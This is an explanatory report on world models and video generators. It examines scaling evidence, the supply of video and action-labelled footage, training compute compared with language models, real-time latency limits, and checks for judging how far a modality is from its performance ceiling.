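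The Flip Test more strongly supports keeping the steps separate. A coding agent that measured distances in the image with short programs solved 93.3% of the pairs based on real-world scenes. Adding a full physics simulation changed only 4 of 761 predictions. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should measure the scene, call a simulator where needed, and leave the drawing to a video model.

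The main drawback is limited generality. StateCraft needs a predefined list of state variables for each environment, and Li and colleagues note that footage with such labels is scarce. They collected over 90 hours of Black Myth: Wukong footage with the game's internal state attached to every frame. This was possible because the game engine already had that information, whereas ordinary video has no engine to supply it.

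### Guidance from a language model

A vision-language model can also supervise a video generator without keeping a formal list of facts. In *CollabVR* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model plans one step, inspects the clip the generator makes, and either accepts the clip or rewrites the instruction and tries again.

This raised the score of the puzzle-trained Wan2.2 on the Very Big Video Reasoning Suite from 0.671 to 0.757. Generating four videos and using the vision-language model to pick the best scored 0.707 and used more compute. The benchmark is scored by fixed rules, so the gain can't come from a judge model scoring its own advice too highly. The gain also came without changing the generator, after extra training videos had stopped helping.

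An interactive model can use only part of this method. CollabVR replaces a faulty clip with a new one, which doesn't work in real-time play because the player has already seen the faulty frames. Genie 4 uses Gemini to plan events, which is closer to what real-time play allows. Both approaches also depend on the generator following instructions. In the Flip Test, the best model still failed on over a quarter of the pairs when the prompt gave the answer.

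### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models should not predict pixels. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and, in some versions, an action. The loss compares the predicted list with the encoder's list for the actual next frame, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. Training needs a safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every frame the same list, which would bring the loss to zero but make the predictions useless.

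A lower loss does not guarantee a more accurate world model here either. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a personal project, applied a small JEPA to Super Mario Bros., representing each frame with 192 numbers. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of nearby goals. When the goal was farther away, Mario could not reliably get past the first major obstacle. The problem may have been in the planning rather than the predictions, but it was not apparent from the good prediction scores.

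An abstract representation also doesn't automatically keep track of hidden objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested a released encoder on videos of real hands with coins edited in, and found that it no longer tracked the coin once the hand closed. The paper used only a handful of these clips and did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's version that takes actions. RoboJEPA, the model whose loss showed signs of levelling off, also takes actions.

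Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, propose a compromise for video diffusion models in which an explicit calculation of motion provides part of the change from one frame's representation to the next, and the network learns the rest. A JEPA doesn't need to draw frames, so it is better suited to robots that plan than to players who want to see a world. A playable version would need a separate model to turn its predictions into pictures.

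### The case for more scale

Larger models did get better at the cube. In the table above, increasing model size from 20 million to a billion parameters doubled frame accuracy with the same number of videos. At a fixed size, more training soon made little difference. The 120-million-parameter model improved from 48.1% to 49.3% when it was trained on 8 million videos instead of 5 million.

The gains from scale may even have sped up. Guo and colleagues fitted one curve to the middle third of their best results, ordered by compute, and another to the final third. Extending the first curve to 3.14 PF-days gives about 74%, but the billion-parameter model reached 83.7%. Reaching 98% would take about 24 PF-days by the later curve and about 420,000 by the earlier one. The researchers rightly treat both curves as illustrations, but the later one leaves open the possibility that scale alone could solve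 this task with a modest amount of compute.

DeepMind's Genie 3 also supports the case for scale. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called its consistency an emergent capability, meaning that the team had not built in a map or a three-dimensional model of the scene. The network learned from video prediction alone to redraw places up to a minute later. Redrawing a place is easier than tracking the hidden side of a cube, since the model has already produced the view it needs and the place usually hasn't changed. DeepMind published no smaller versions of Genie 3 for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the consistency came from a larger model, better footage or a longer history.

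## How much data and compute is left for world models?

Developers have trained world models on only a small part of the video online. The largest world-model training run with published details used about a hundredth as much compute as the largest documented language-model run. World models therefore seem to have more room to grow than language models, whose developers may soon use up the public text. But very little footage comes with a record of the actions that produced it, and a model that must generate 24 frames a second can use only part of the compute its developers could afford.

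### How much video is there?

Ethan Zuckerman and Jason Baumgartner estimated the number of videos on YouTube by trying random 11-character video codes and multiplying the share that led to a video by the number of possible codes. TidBITS's *How Big Is YouTube?* (2024) reports their estimate of 13.3 billion videos, 4 billion of them posted in 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* used a similar count and an average length of just over ten minutes to estimate that all online video totaled about 10 trillion seconds, or 2.8 billion hours, in 2024.

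Public text is closer to running out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

The stocks of text and video are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Epoch AI guesses that a second of video is worth about 22 text tokens as training data, which would make all online video worth 220 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the stock of text. Its plausible range is 2 to 290 tokens, so video could also be worth several times as much as text. A world model has to generate every frame and processes far more tokens per second of video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes Nvidia's latest family of models for robots and cars, which fit at most 300 frames of 720p video into a window of 74,000 tokens. At 24 frames a second,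 that is up to 5,900 tokens per second of video.

### From raw hours to usable hours

Most raw footage is unsuitable for training. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia collected about 20 million hours of video for the first version of Cosmos and extracted about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds. Even if every clip lasted 60 seconds, they would total about 1.7 million hours, less than a tenth of the original footage. Nvidia split the videos at every cut so that the model would not learn that one place can suddenly turn into another. It also removed near-duplicates and clips that showed little about how the world behaves.

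For Cosmos 3, Nvidia started with 3 billion videos and kept 347.7 million clips. One video can yield several clips, so at most 12% of the videos contributed clips. The two versions of Cosmos give very different impressions of how much video is left. The first used 0.7% as many hours of video as Epoch AI estimates are on the whole internet. Cosmos 3 started with more than a fifth as many videos as YouTube had in early 2024, although Nvidia does not give the total length of these videos, which may not have come from YouTube.

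The variety of available video is a tighter limit than the number of hours. *Cosmos 3* reports that even this much footage contains too few examples of rare but important scenes, such as warehouses and robots at work, so Nvidia generated synthetic video to fill the gaps. Video games are much better covered. Nearly 30% of the videos in a random YouTube sample that researchers sorted by hand were about video games, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), though some of those showed people talking about games rather than playing them.

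Developers may not be allowed to use everything they can download. Epoch AI doubts that copyright will greatly reduce the supply of training text, because individual authors struggle to prove that a company used their work and large publishers can sell licenses. Copyright may still keep developers from using some of the best sources. Video could be harder to obtain, since much of it is on YouTube, whose owner, Google, competes with most other developers. Nvidia used both proprietary collections and public internet video but does not say how much of each. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many hours of video a developer could lawfully use.

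### Footage that records actions

A street looks different a second later if the driver brakes. A model learns this most directly from footage that also records the driver's actions, but such footage is scarce.

| Footage | Hours | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|
| All online video | About 2.8 billion | Almost none |
| First Cosmos, raw | 20 million | Almost none |
| First Cosmos, clips kept | At most 1.7 million | Almost none |
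| Bleeding Edge, the combat game used by Microsoft | About 75,000 | Controller inputs |
| Cosmos 3, head-mounted cameras | 41,300 | Head and hand positions |
| RoboJEPA, 12 kinds of robot | 15,000 | Robot movements |
| Cosmos 3, driving | 10,000 | The car's path |
| Rocket League model | 10,000 | Four players' key presses |
| Cosmos 3, robots | 5,400 | Robot movements |
| Cosmos 3, camera motion | 4,600 | Camera path, estimated from the video |

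The four Cosmos 3 collections total 61,300 hours, or one hour for every 45,000 hours of video online. Robot data is especially slow to collect because a robot has to act to produce it, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* warns that an inexperienced robot can damage itself and its surroundings. More than four-fifths of Cosmos 3's robot hours come from one make of robot.

Games are probably the easiest source of action data, because the software already receives every key press and a publisher only has to save it. Microsoft's recordings of one game are longer than all of Cosmos 3's action data combined. But they cover only that game's arenas and rules, so a model trained on them would learn little about how a cup tips over.

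Software can also add some labels after the video is recorded. Nvidia got its camera-motion data by estimating the camera's path in ordinary clips and discarding those where the estimate looked unreliable. This works because a moving camera changes the whole picture, but the same method would not reveal how hard a hand squeezed an object. Latent actions, which a model infers from unlabelled video, extend the idea to other visible changes but also miss what the video doesn't show.

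### What repetition can replace

Developers who run short of data can train on it several times. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth for language models. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and after that the value of each pass declined. They fitted this formula:

D = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant R* was about 15, so four passes are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much, and endless repetition to only about 16 times as much.

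Diffusion models seem to tolerate much more repetition. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that diffusion text models could make about 100 passes over their data before repeated text became clearly worse than new text. Similarly, in the driving study's test, nearly 200 passes over 1% of the footage raised the loss only slightly. Since most world models use diffusion, their developers may be able to reuse footage more times than language model developers can reuse text.

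Training on the same footage repeatedly cannot add events that the footage lacks. For example, a hundred passes over a recording of a driver braking will not show a model what would have happened if the driver had swerved.

### Does vision need more data than language?

The best evidence that vision needs more data comes from *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and New York University. They trained networks from scratch to predict text and to generate images by diffusion. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and separately found the size with the lowest loss for text and images.

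| | Power of compute for the best model size | Power of compute for the best amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Language, dense network | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Vision, dense network | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Language, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Vision, mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, the optimal amount of vision data grows as model size to the power 1.70 (0.63/0.37), and the optimal amount of language data grows as model size to the power 1.13 (0.53/0.47). The ratio of vision data to language data therefore grows as model size to the power 0.57. It rises 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion. For mixture-of-experts networks, the same calculation gives a rise of less than fivefold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

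These exponents may not apply to world models, because Tong and colleagues measured the vision loss on still images. The studies of video give different exponents. The Kuaishou results imply that data should grow as compute to the power 0.59, close to Meta's figure, but the driving results imply an exponent of only 0.22.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar data exponents for language (about 0.35) and image-and-text data (0.31 to 0.38) in models that take in images but produce only text. Vision's greater need for data may therefore come from generating images.

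### Can ordinary video replace action data?

A second experiment by Tong and colleagues bears more directly on world models. They used recordings of moving robots from an earlier project called Navigation World Model. The network receives four frames and a movement written as text, and predicts the resulting view. To test it, the researchers had a search program try eight-step routes inside the network and pick the one whose predicted final view looked most like a picture of the goal. They then measured how far the chosen route strayed from the real one.

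Doubling the navigation data from 50 billion to 100 billion tokens improved the routes moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead of more navigation data improved them more. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1%, or 2 billion tokens, improved performance very little.

General video can apparently replace much of the action-labelled footage, at least for moving through a scene. Ordinary videos contain plenty of camera movement, so the model mostly has to learn which command goes with which movement. Dreamer 4 likewise needed only a few labelled recordings to learn Minecraft's controls. Neither result shows that 1% would be enough for pouring or gripping, which depend on forces that a camera records poorly.

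If 1% action data were always enough, Cosmos 3's 61,300 hours of it could accompany about 6 million hours of general video, several times what Nvidia kept for the first Cosmos. Nvidia's actual mixture is close to this. Action data made up a quarter of a later training stage, which accounted for about a tenth of the larger model's tokens. If that quarter was also counted in tokens, action data made up about 2.4% of all the model's training tokens.

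### The gap in training compute

Until 2020 the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers then scaled up language models much faster, and models trained only on vision never caught up.

| Model | Kind | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| First Genie, 2024 | World model | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
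| GPT-3.5, 2022 | Language | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, 2026 | Video, with or without actions | 4 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Movie Gen, 2024 | Video | Slightly under 10^25 |
| Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, 2024–2025 | Video | Probably above 10^25 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Language | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3, 2025 | Language | 4.6 × 10^26 |

The Cosmos 3 figure is calculated from Nvidia's published details. The larger model's generator has 32 billion parameters and processed 19.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 3.8 × 10^24 operations. This excludes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which would more than triple the total if every clip were as long as the context window allows. It also excludes the compute used to train Qwen3-VL, the Alibaba model that Nvidia started from.

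xAI's Grok-3 therefore used between 35 and 120 times as much compute as Cosmos 3, and nearly 50 times as much as Meta's Movie Gen. The gap may be smaller for OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. Epoch AI has no numerical estimate for either, but places both above 10^25 operations because people preferred their videos to Movie Gen's and OpenAI and Google had more computing power than Meta. Grok-3 used about 7,000 times as much compute as the first Genie, but Google has not disclosed the figures for Genie 3 or Genie 4.

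Language models have probably moved further ahead since February 2025, when Grok-3 became the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in 2024, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 operations by June 2026, when Nvidia published Cosmos 3. The gap would then be 200- to 800-fold.

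Cosmos 3 used more compute than GPT-3.5 and less than GPT-4, which places it a year or two later in the history of language models than the "2021" that members of the Genie team gave for world models. The comparison is rough, because the same amount of compute may not bring the same progress in video as in text.

Chip supply is unlikely to prevent world models from catching up. Epoch AI estimated that chip production could support a single training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations by 2030, with a range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* also argues that scaling will probably continue until then. But a company would have to decide to devote that much compute to a world model.

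Whether there is enough video depends on which exponent is right. A developer matching Grok-3's compute would use 120 times as much as Cosmos 3 did. The model would then need about three times as much data by the driving study's exponent, or 20 times as much by Meta's. In early 2024, all of YouTube held only about 4.4 times as many videos as Nvidia started with. If the same share survived filtering and Nvidia had used each clip once, the developer would need about five passes over everything on YouTube to reach 20 times the data. Diffusion training can probably tolerate that much repetition, so data need not prevent a hundredfold increase in compute. A much larger increase could be difficult if Meta's exponent holds for video.

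### Forty-two milliseconds for each frame

Interactive models also have only 42 milliseconds for each frame at 24 frames a second, and more training compute does not remove that limit. A language model can work on a hard question for minutes, but a player will notice if a world model takes even a tenth of a second longer on a difficult scene.

A rough calculation shows how large a model can run at that speed. One pass through a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, so:

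operations per second = 2 × parameters × tokens per second × denoising passes

A 32-billion-parameter generator that processes 5,900 tokens a second in four passes needs about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 can do 2 × 10^15 at low precision, and Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve about 40% of that. At the same efficiency, two H100s would be enough for four passes, and 64 passes would need about 30.

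Visual memory can require more computation than the rest of the model. To keep a scene consistent, the network compares each new token with the tokens of earlier frames. A minute of history contains about 355,000 tokens at this rate. In a network shaped like the larger Cosmos 3 model, comparing each new token with all of them would take nearly 12 times as many operations as the rest of the model's work. A single player would then need about 24 processors instead of two. Developers can compress the history or keep less of it, but otherwise a longer memory leaves less time to run a larger model.

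Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, modeled how the latency of open video generators depends on resolution, clip length and the number of denoising steps. Distillation has already cut some world models to four steps or fewer, so going down to one step would reduce their step count by at most another factor of four.

Faster chips help only gradually. Epoch AI reports that leading AI processors improve by 44% a year, so a tenfold gain takes more than six years. Training compute grows fourfold a year, which makes it ten times larger in less than two years. A company can assign more processors to each player, but this raises the cost of every minute of play, and the processors lose time exchanging results.

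Developers can still train a small model for longer. Nvidia trained its 8-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 generator on 31 trillion tokens before adding actions, 1.7 times as many as it used for the 32-billion-parameter version. Developers can also train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one. It is uncertain how much of the large model's accuracy the smaller one would keep, especially in tracking hidden state, which small models in the Rubik's Cube study did poorly without labels.

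The time limit also makes it hard for world models to improve as reasoning models did, by doing more computation before answering. Genie 4 partly avoids the problem by letting Gemini plan events while the frames continue. Robots can compute their movements in advance. *Cosmos 3* describes a version that controls a robot arm by producing 32 movements at once and carrying them out at 15 a second, so each round of computation covers about two seconds. A playable world model cannot work ahead this way because it has to wait for the next key press.

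These limits apply only when a person or physical robot is waiting for the next frame. A company that trains a robot's control program inside a world model can use a larger model, a longer memory and more denoising steps, and let each simulated second take a minute to compute. But the same money would then buy less training.

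## How can you tell where a modality sits on its curve?

Seven checks can help show whether a kind of model still has much to gain from more data and compute. Researchers have run most of them on some world model or video generator, but nobody seems to have published all seven for a single model.

1. Fit the prediction loss against training compute, and separate the reducible part from the irreducible part.
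2. Use the fit to forecast the loss of a larger run, then train it.
3. Hold training exposure fixed, cut the amount of distinct data, and see how much the loss rises.
4. Compare the compute used so far with the largest runs in any modality.
5. Measure accuracy on a real task at several model sizes.
6. Find out whether that measure still has room to improve.
7. Work out what compute multiplier recent methods brought.

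A single check can mislead. For example, loss may flatten because models have learned nearly all they can, because they need more varied data, or because the learning rate is badly set.

### The three regions of a learning curve

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) divides the learning curve, a plot of error against the amount of training data, into three regions. With very little data, a model can only guess. In the middle region, the error falls as a power law. Finally, the curve flattens near an error that more data can't remove, because the outcome is partly random or some examples are mislabeled.

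The researchers at the Chinese company Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They found a power-law region in all four areas and reached the final region only on toy problems.

In their speech results, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours, while larger models kept improving. Testing only the smallest model would have wrongly suggested that more audio doesn't help. The curve for a whole modality should therefore use the best model at each budget, whatever its size.

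Even then, a flat stretch may reflect a limit of the model rather than of the data. Hestness and colleagues suggest comparing the model with people who are given the same information, since a model that does worse than people can probably improve. By that standard, video generators have plenty of room to improve on puzzles, where people still far outscore them.

### Finding the part that scaling can remove

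The driving study makes a good worked example because its researchers tested their law on a larger model. With compute C in trillions of operations, the law is:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 C^(-0.154)

The irreducible loss, or floor, is 0.0522. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(-0.15443), or about 0.70, which removes about 30% of it. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.15443), or about 89, times as much compute.

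An 89-fold increase in compute is large, but other developers have already used more than it would require. The 9-billion-parameter driving model used about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. Multiplying that by 89 gives 1.5 × 10^23, a little over twice what the first Genie used and less than a twentieth of what Cosmos 3 used. Matching the largest documented language-model run would take about 270,000 times the driving model's compute. If the law held that far, the extra compute would remove 86% of the remaining reducible loss. Such a long extrapolation is not trustworthy, and 5,500 hours of footage might not support a run of that size. Still, the comparison shows that driving models use far less compute than companies are able to supply.

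### Testing the forecast on a larger run

For the 9-billion-parameter model, Besnier and colleagues forecast a loss of 0.0753 and got 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. Subtracting the floor, which no model could remove, gives a fairer test:

- Predicted reducible loss: 0.0753 − 0.0522 = 0.0231
- Actual reducible loss: 0.0781 − 0.0522 = 0.0259

The actual reducible loss is 12% higher than the law predicts. It would predict a loss that high for a model trained with about half the compute, since 1.12^(1/0.154) ≈ 2.1.

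The forecast assumed 10 million training clips, but the run used 12 million, so the miss was slightly worse than this. For 12 million clips, the law predicts about 0.0747. The reducible loss was therefore 15% higher than predicted, as if the model had used only 40% of its compute.

A miss like this may mean that the curve is flattening or, as Besnier and colleagues suspect here, that the larger run used a poor learning rate. When some of Hestness and colleagues' language models began to fall short of the power law, larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Training models at intermediate sizes helps to tell the two explanations apart, and Besnier and colleagues say that models with 3 billion to 4 billion parameters would have made their estimates more precise.

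The accuracy of language model loss forecasts depends heavily on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) uses Delphi, a set of 88 training runs that share one recipe. The standard formula from the Chinchilla work, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, missed the losses of the seven larger ones by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018. The best method in the comparison, which used a pretrained prediction network to correct the standard formula, missed by 0.009. Its error was 0.005 for runs with just over three times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and 0.032 for one with 333 times as much.

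A different formula can also reduce the error. *Skaling* (2026) tests several on 112 compute-intensive language-model runs. One, which lets the effects of model size and data interact, has an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the standard formula's.

### The same calculation for a language model

Hoffmann and colleagues published a scaling law for language models with separate terms for model size and data. As with the driving laws, the exponent for compute is ab/(a + b), where a is the exponent for model size and b the exponent for data. Their values of a = 0.339 and b = 0.285 give a compute exponent of 0.155, almost the same as for driving video.

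*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked that law without access to the original results. The team recovered 240 training runs from the position and color of each dot in a published plot and refitted the same formula. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a higher floor. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

| | Driving video | Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, Besiroglu and colleagues |
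|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of loss | Squared error | Nats per token | Nats per token |
| Irreducible loss | 0.052 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 89 times | 88 times | 49 times |
| Loss of a large model | 0.078 (9-billion-parameter model) | 1.92 (Chinchilla, by the formula) | 1.97 (Chinchilla, by the formula) |
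| Reducible part of that loss | 0.026 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The two text laws give total losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 3%. But under the original law, scale could still reduce Chinchilla's loss by 45% more than under the other law, and halving that remaining loss would take nearly twice as much compute.

The raw losses for video and text measure different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better. A language model's loss measures how little probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of 1.92 nats means that this probability was about 15%, as a geometric average. The driving model's loss of 0.078 is the squared error of a predicted direction in a compressed space.

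The scales also depend on arbitrary choices. A tokenizer that cut the same text into twice as many pieces would roughly halve the loss per token, even if the model predicted the text no better. For video, the size of the errors depends on the encoder and on the mixture of noise levels in training. Besnier and colleagues favored high noise, where the correct direction is harder to predict. Even the reducible share of the total loss (a third for driving, about a tenth for Chinchilla) therefore doesn't show which model is closer to the end of its curve.

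Exponents and halving factors don't depend on the units, so they are safer to compare. They measure how quickly the reducible loss shrinks, but not how much better a model becomes at anything people care about. Halving the reducible loss might help a driving model generate traffic lights correctly, or it might only make the trees in its video sharper.

### How far down is the floor?

The irreducible loss is the least certain number in these calculations. Even the best driving model's loss is 50% above the fitted irreducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in this estimate also distorts the exponent.

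In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of language-model runs in the usual way, then searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well. For one set, reaching a given loss took 14 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic. For another, it took 146 times as much.

Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed 75-fold. A halving factor such as 89 therefore needs an uncertainty range. Besnier and colleagues published none, and their result could easily be several times too high or too low.

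Published ranges can be too narrow as well. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers points from the same Chinchilla plot. Its range for the exponent that sets the best model size is more than forty times as wide as the original, though the main finding that model size and data should grow together still holds.

Forecasts also become less certain the further they extrapolate. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), an error in the exponent has a larger effect with each further multiplication of compute, and having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty. A forecast for ten times the compute is much safer than one for a thousand times.

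### Curves that bend or break

Choosing the wrong formula can mislead more than a poor fit. For RoboJEPA on simulated kitchens, the ordinary power law and the curved one give very different floors, meaning the error that scaling can't remove. Based on their published constants, scaling beyond the compute of the largest run could remove about 57% of the error at that point if the ordinary law holds, but only about 7% if the curved one does. The 7% figure is more believable because the curved law predicted the larger models better.

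Some curves change slope at a particular point. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this. With one break, it is:

y = a + b x^(-c) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(-gf)

Here y is the error or another measure, x is the amount of compute or data, and a is the limit that y approaches. The reducible part of y falls with exponent c when x is far below d, because the bracket is then close to 1, and with exponent c + g when x is far above d. The break is therefore at d, g is the change in slope, and a smaller f makes the change more abrupt.

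The broken law gave the best forecasts for 69% of the tasks in a collection of vision tests, and the next best formula did so for 14%. On language tests, the broken law was best for 75%. But a more flexible formula does not always forecast better. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more general successor that handles several inputs at once. When Zholus and colleagues tried both on RoboJEPA's simulated kitchens, the successor's forecasts were off by 0.0057, compared with 0.0037 for the ordinary power law and 0.0018 for the broken law.

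No formula can reliably predict a sharp break. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only if their data included runs with at least 720 examples. They still needed runs with 415 examples in a simulation without random variation, so measuring the points before the break more carefully would not have been enough. A smooth curve for today's world models therefore doesn't rule out a sudden improvement or slowdown at ten times the compute.

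### Is data the limit?

The driving study cut the footage by 99% while holding training exposure fixed, and the loss rose by only 0.0041. That increase is about 10% of the loss above the floor, roughly what the compute law predicts from cutting compute by slightly less than half.

Researchers should repeat the test at several model sizes, because larger models use up a fixed collection of data sooner. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, using a law with separate inputs for distinct data, repetition and model size. The law gave good predictions for three runs that used twice as much compute as any run used to fit it.

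The test footage also matters, because a model trained on too little variety will show that weakness sooner in unfamiliar places. The driving study's test clips resemble its training clips, whereas Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA only on scenes absent from its training data.

### Scores that jump or stall while the loss falls

Task scores are harder to forecast than losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

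Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the comparison. One reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but it did show one in another set of models with a wider range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. A simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Predicting loss first and then accuracy worked less well because the errors compounded. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites evidence that loss tracks a language model's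 ability closely if the training data stays the same.

That rule failed for the Rubik's Cube videos, even though Guo and colleagues trained every model on the same videos in the same order. One likely reason is that they measured loss on real frames but accuracy on long rollouts, where one wrong sticker makes everything after it wrong. This mismatch always arises when world models are used, so the reassuring results from language models may not carry over to world models.

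RoboJEPA shows how abrupt the gains can be. In simulated kitchens, models learned to move the robot's arm to a target at around 10^20 training operations. At around 3 × 10^20, they learned to do so while holding an object, and at about 10^21 they began to get around obstacles. No model could push an object toward a target until about 10^22. Prediction error fell steadily over the whole range. A team that stopped at 5 × 10^21 operations would have scored zero on pushing and might have decided that its approach could not learn the task.

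An easier version of a task can reveal progress before scores on the full task improve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for language models by adding hints of varying strength to benchmark questions. It fits one scaling law to both compute and hint level, then uses it to forecast scores without hints. Similarly, in the cube study, small models that all scored 0% on the ninth turn unaided performed differently from one another when given real footage of the earlier turns.

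### Room to improve, and the value of new methods

A flat score is hard to interpret without knowing the best score a perfect model could get. Guo and colleagues checked whether their encoder limited that score by compressing and restoring 100 real cube videos. Every sticker they needed to score survived, so the encoder would not keep a perfect model from reaching 100%. For scores that compare generated footage with real footage, where lower is better, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable score by comparing two sets of real clips.

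Using more than one score also helps, because a single score can wrongly suggest a ceiling. When the driving model grew from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters, one video score got slightly worse. After both models learned to follow a given path, the larger one did better on the same measure, scoring 24.7 to the smaller one's 32.9 (lower is better), so the score still had room to improve.

A new method's compute multiplier helps explain a slowdown. If a change to the training target adds little compute but saves a great deal, the old curve mostly reflected the old target. For example, teaching a small model the cube's hidden colors let it match a model trained with 30 times the compute. If neither new methods nor more scale improves the models much, they are more likely to be near a real limit.

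The multiplier needs testing at more than one scale. Training RoboJEPA on ten-step rollouts in its last phase cost more per step and paid off only above about 10^21 operations. In a smaller experiment, it would have looked like a waste. Above that level, it lowered the fitted floor, and it also repaired the relation between compute and success on the obstacle task. With two-step rollouts, a 300-million-parameter model had done better there than a 1-billion-parameter one. (The new recipe also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not deserve all the credit.)

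### Four diagnoses

The checks point to four common conditions, and a modality can have more than one. The percentages in the table are rough judgments of how likely each verdict on world models is to be right.

| Diagnosis | Signs | Verdict for world models in December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early on the curve | Larger runs keep lowering the loss, roughly as forecast; the largest runs are far smaller than those in other modalities | Yes, for models with published details | 85% |
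| Short of data | The loss rises when distinct data is cut at fixed exposure; new data helps much more than repeats | No, for ordinary video | 70% |
| | | Yes, for recordings of actions, especially handling objects | 65% |
| Near the ceiling | Every well-fitting curve leaves little reducible loss; accuracy is close to that of people or real footage; new methods add little | No | 90% |
| Wrong objective | The loss falls but accuracy does not follow; larger models do worse than smaller ones; a change of training target brings a large gain | Partly: predicting frames teaches hidden state poorly | 75% |

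The safest conclusion is that world models are still below their ceiling, because several kinds of evidence support it. Models still fail tests that people or simple programs pass, and new training targets still bring large gains. RoboJEPA is the main exception, since its error seems close to a floor. But that floor moved when the training changed, and RoboJEPA does not generate frames.

World models are probably early on their curve, but the main uncertainty is how much compute Google used to train Genie 3 and Genie 4. If either took about as much compute as the largest language models, the best world models would be much further along than the published ones.

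The evidence about the objective is strong but narrow, because it comes mostly from cubes, puzzles and simulated robots, where researchers can check every answer. The confidence is not higher because the cube results don't rule out that enough scale would solve the problem without a new target.

Data is the hardest condition to judge because the driving study reduced the amount of footage for only one mid-sized model, which received no actions, and the evidence on action recordings is indirect. A direct test would train world models of several sizes on the same number of samples, reducing only the amount of distinct footage with recorded actions. It would then measure how often an object ends up where the action should have put it.

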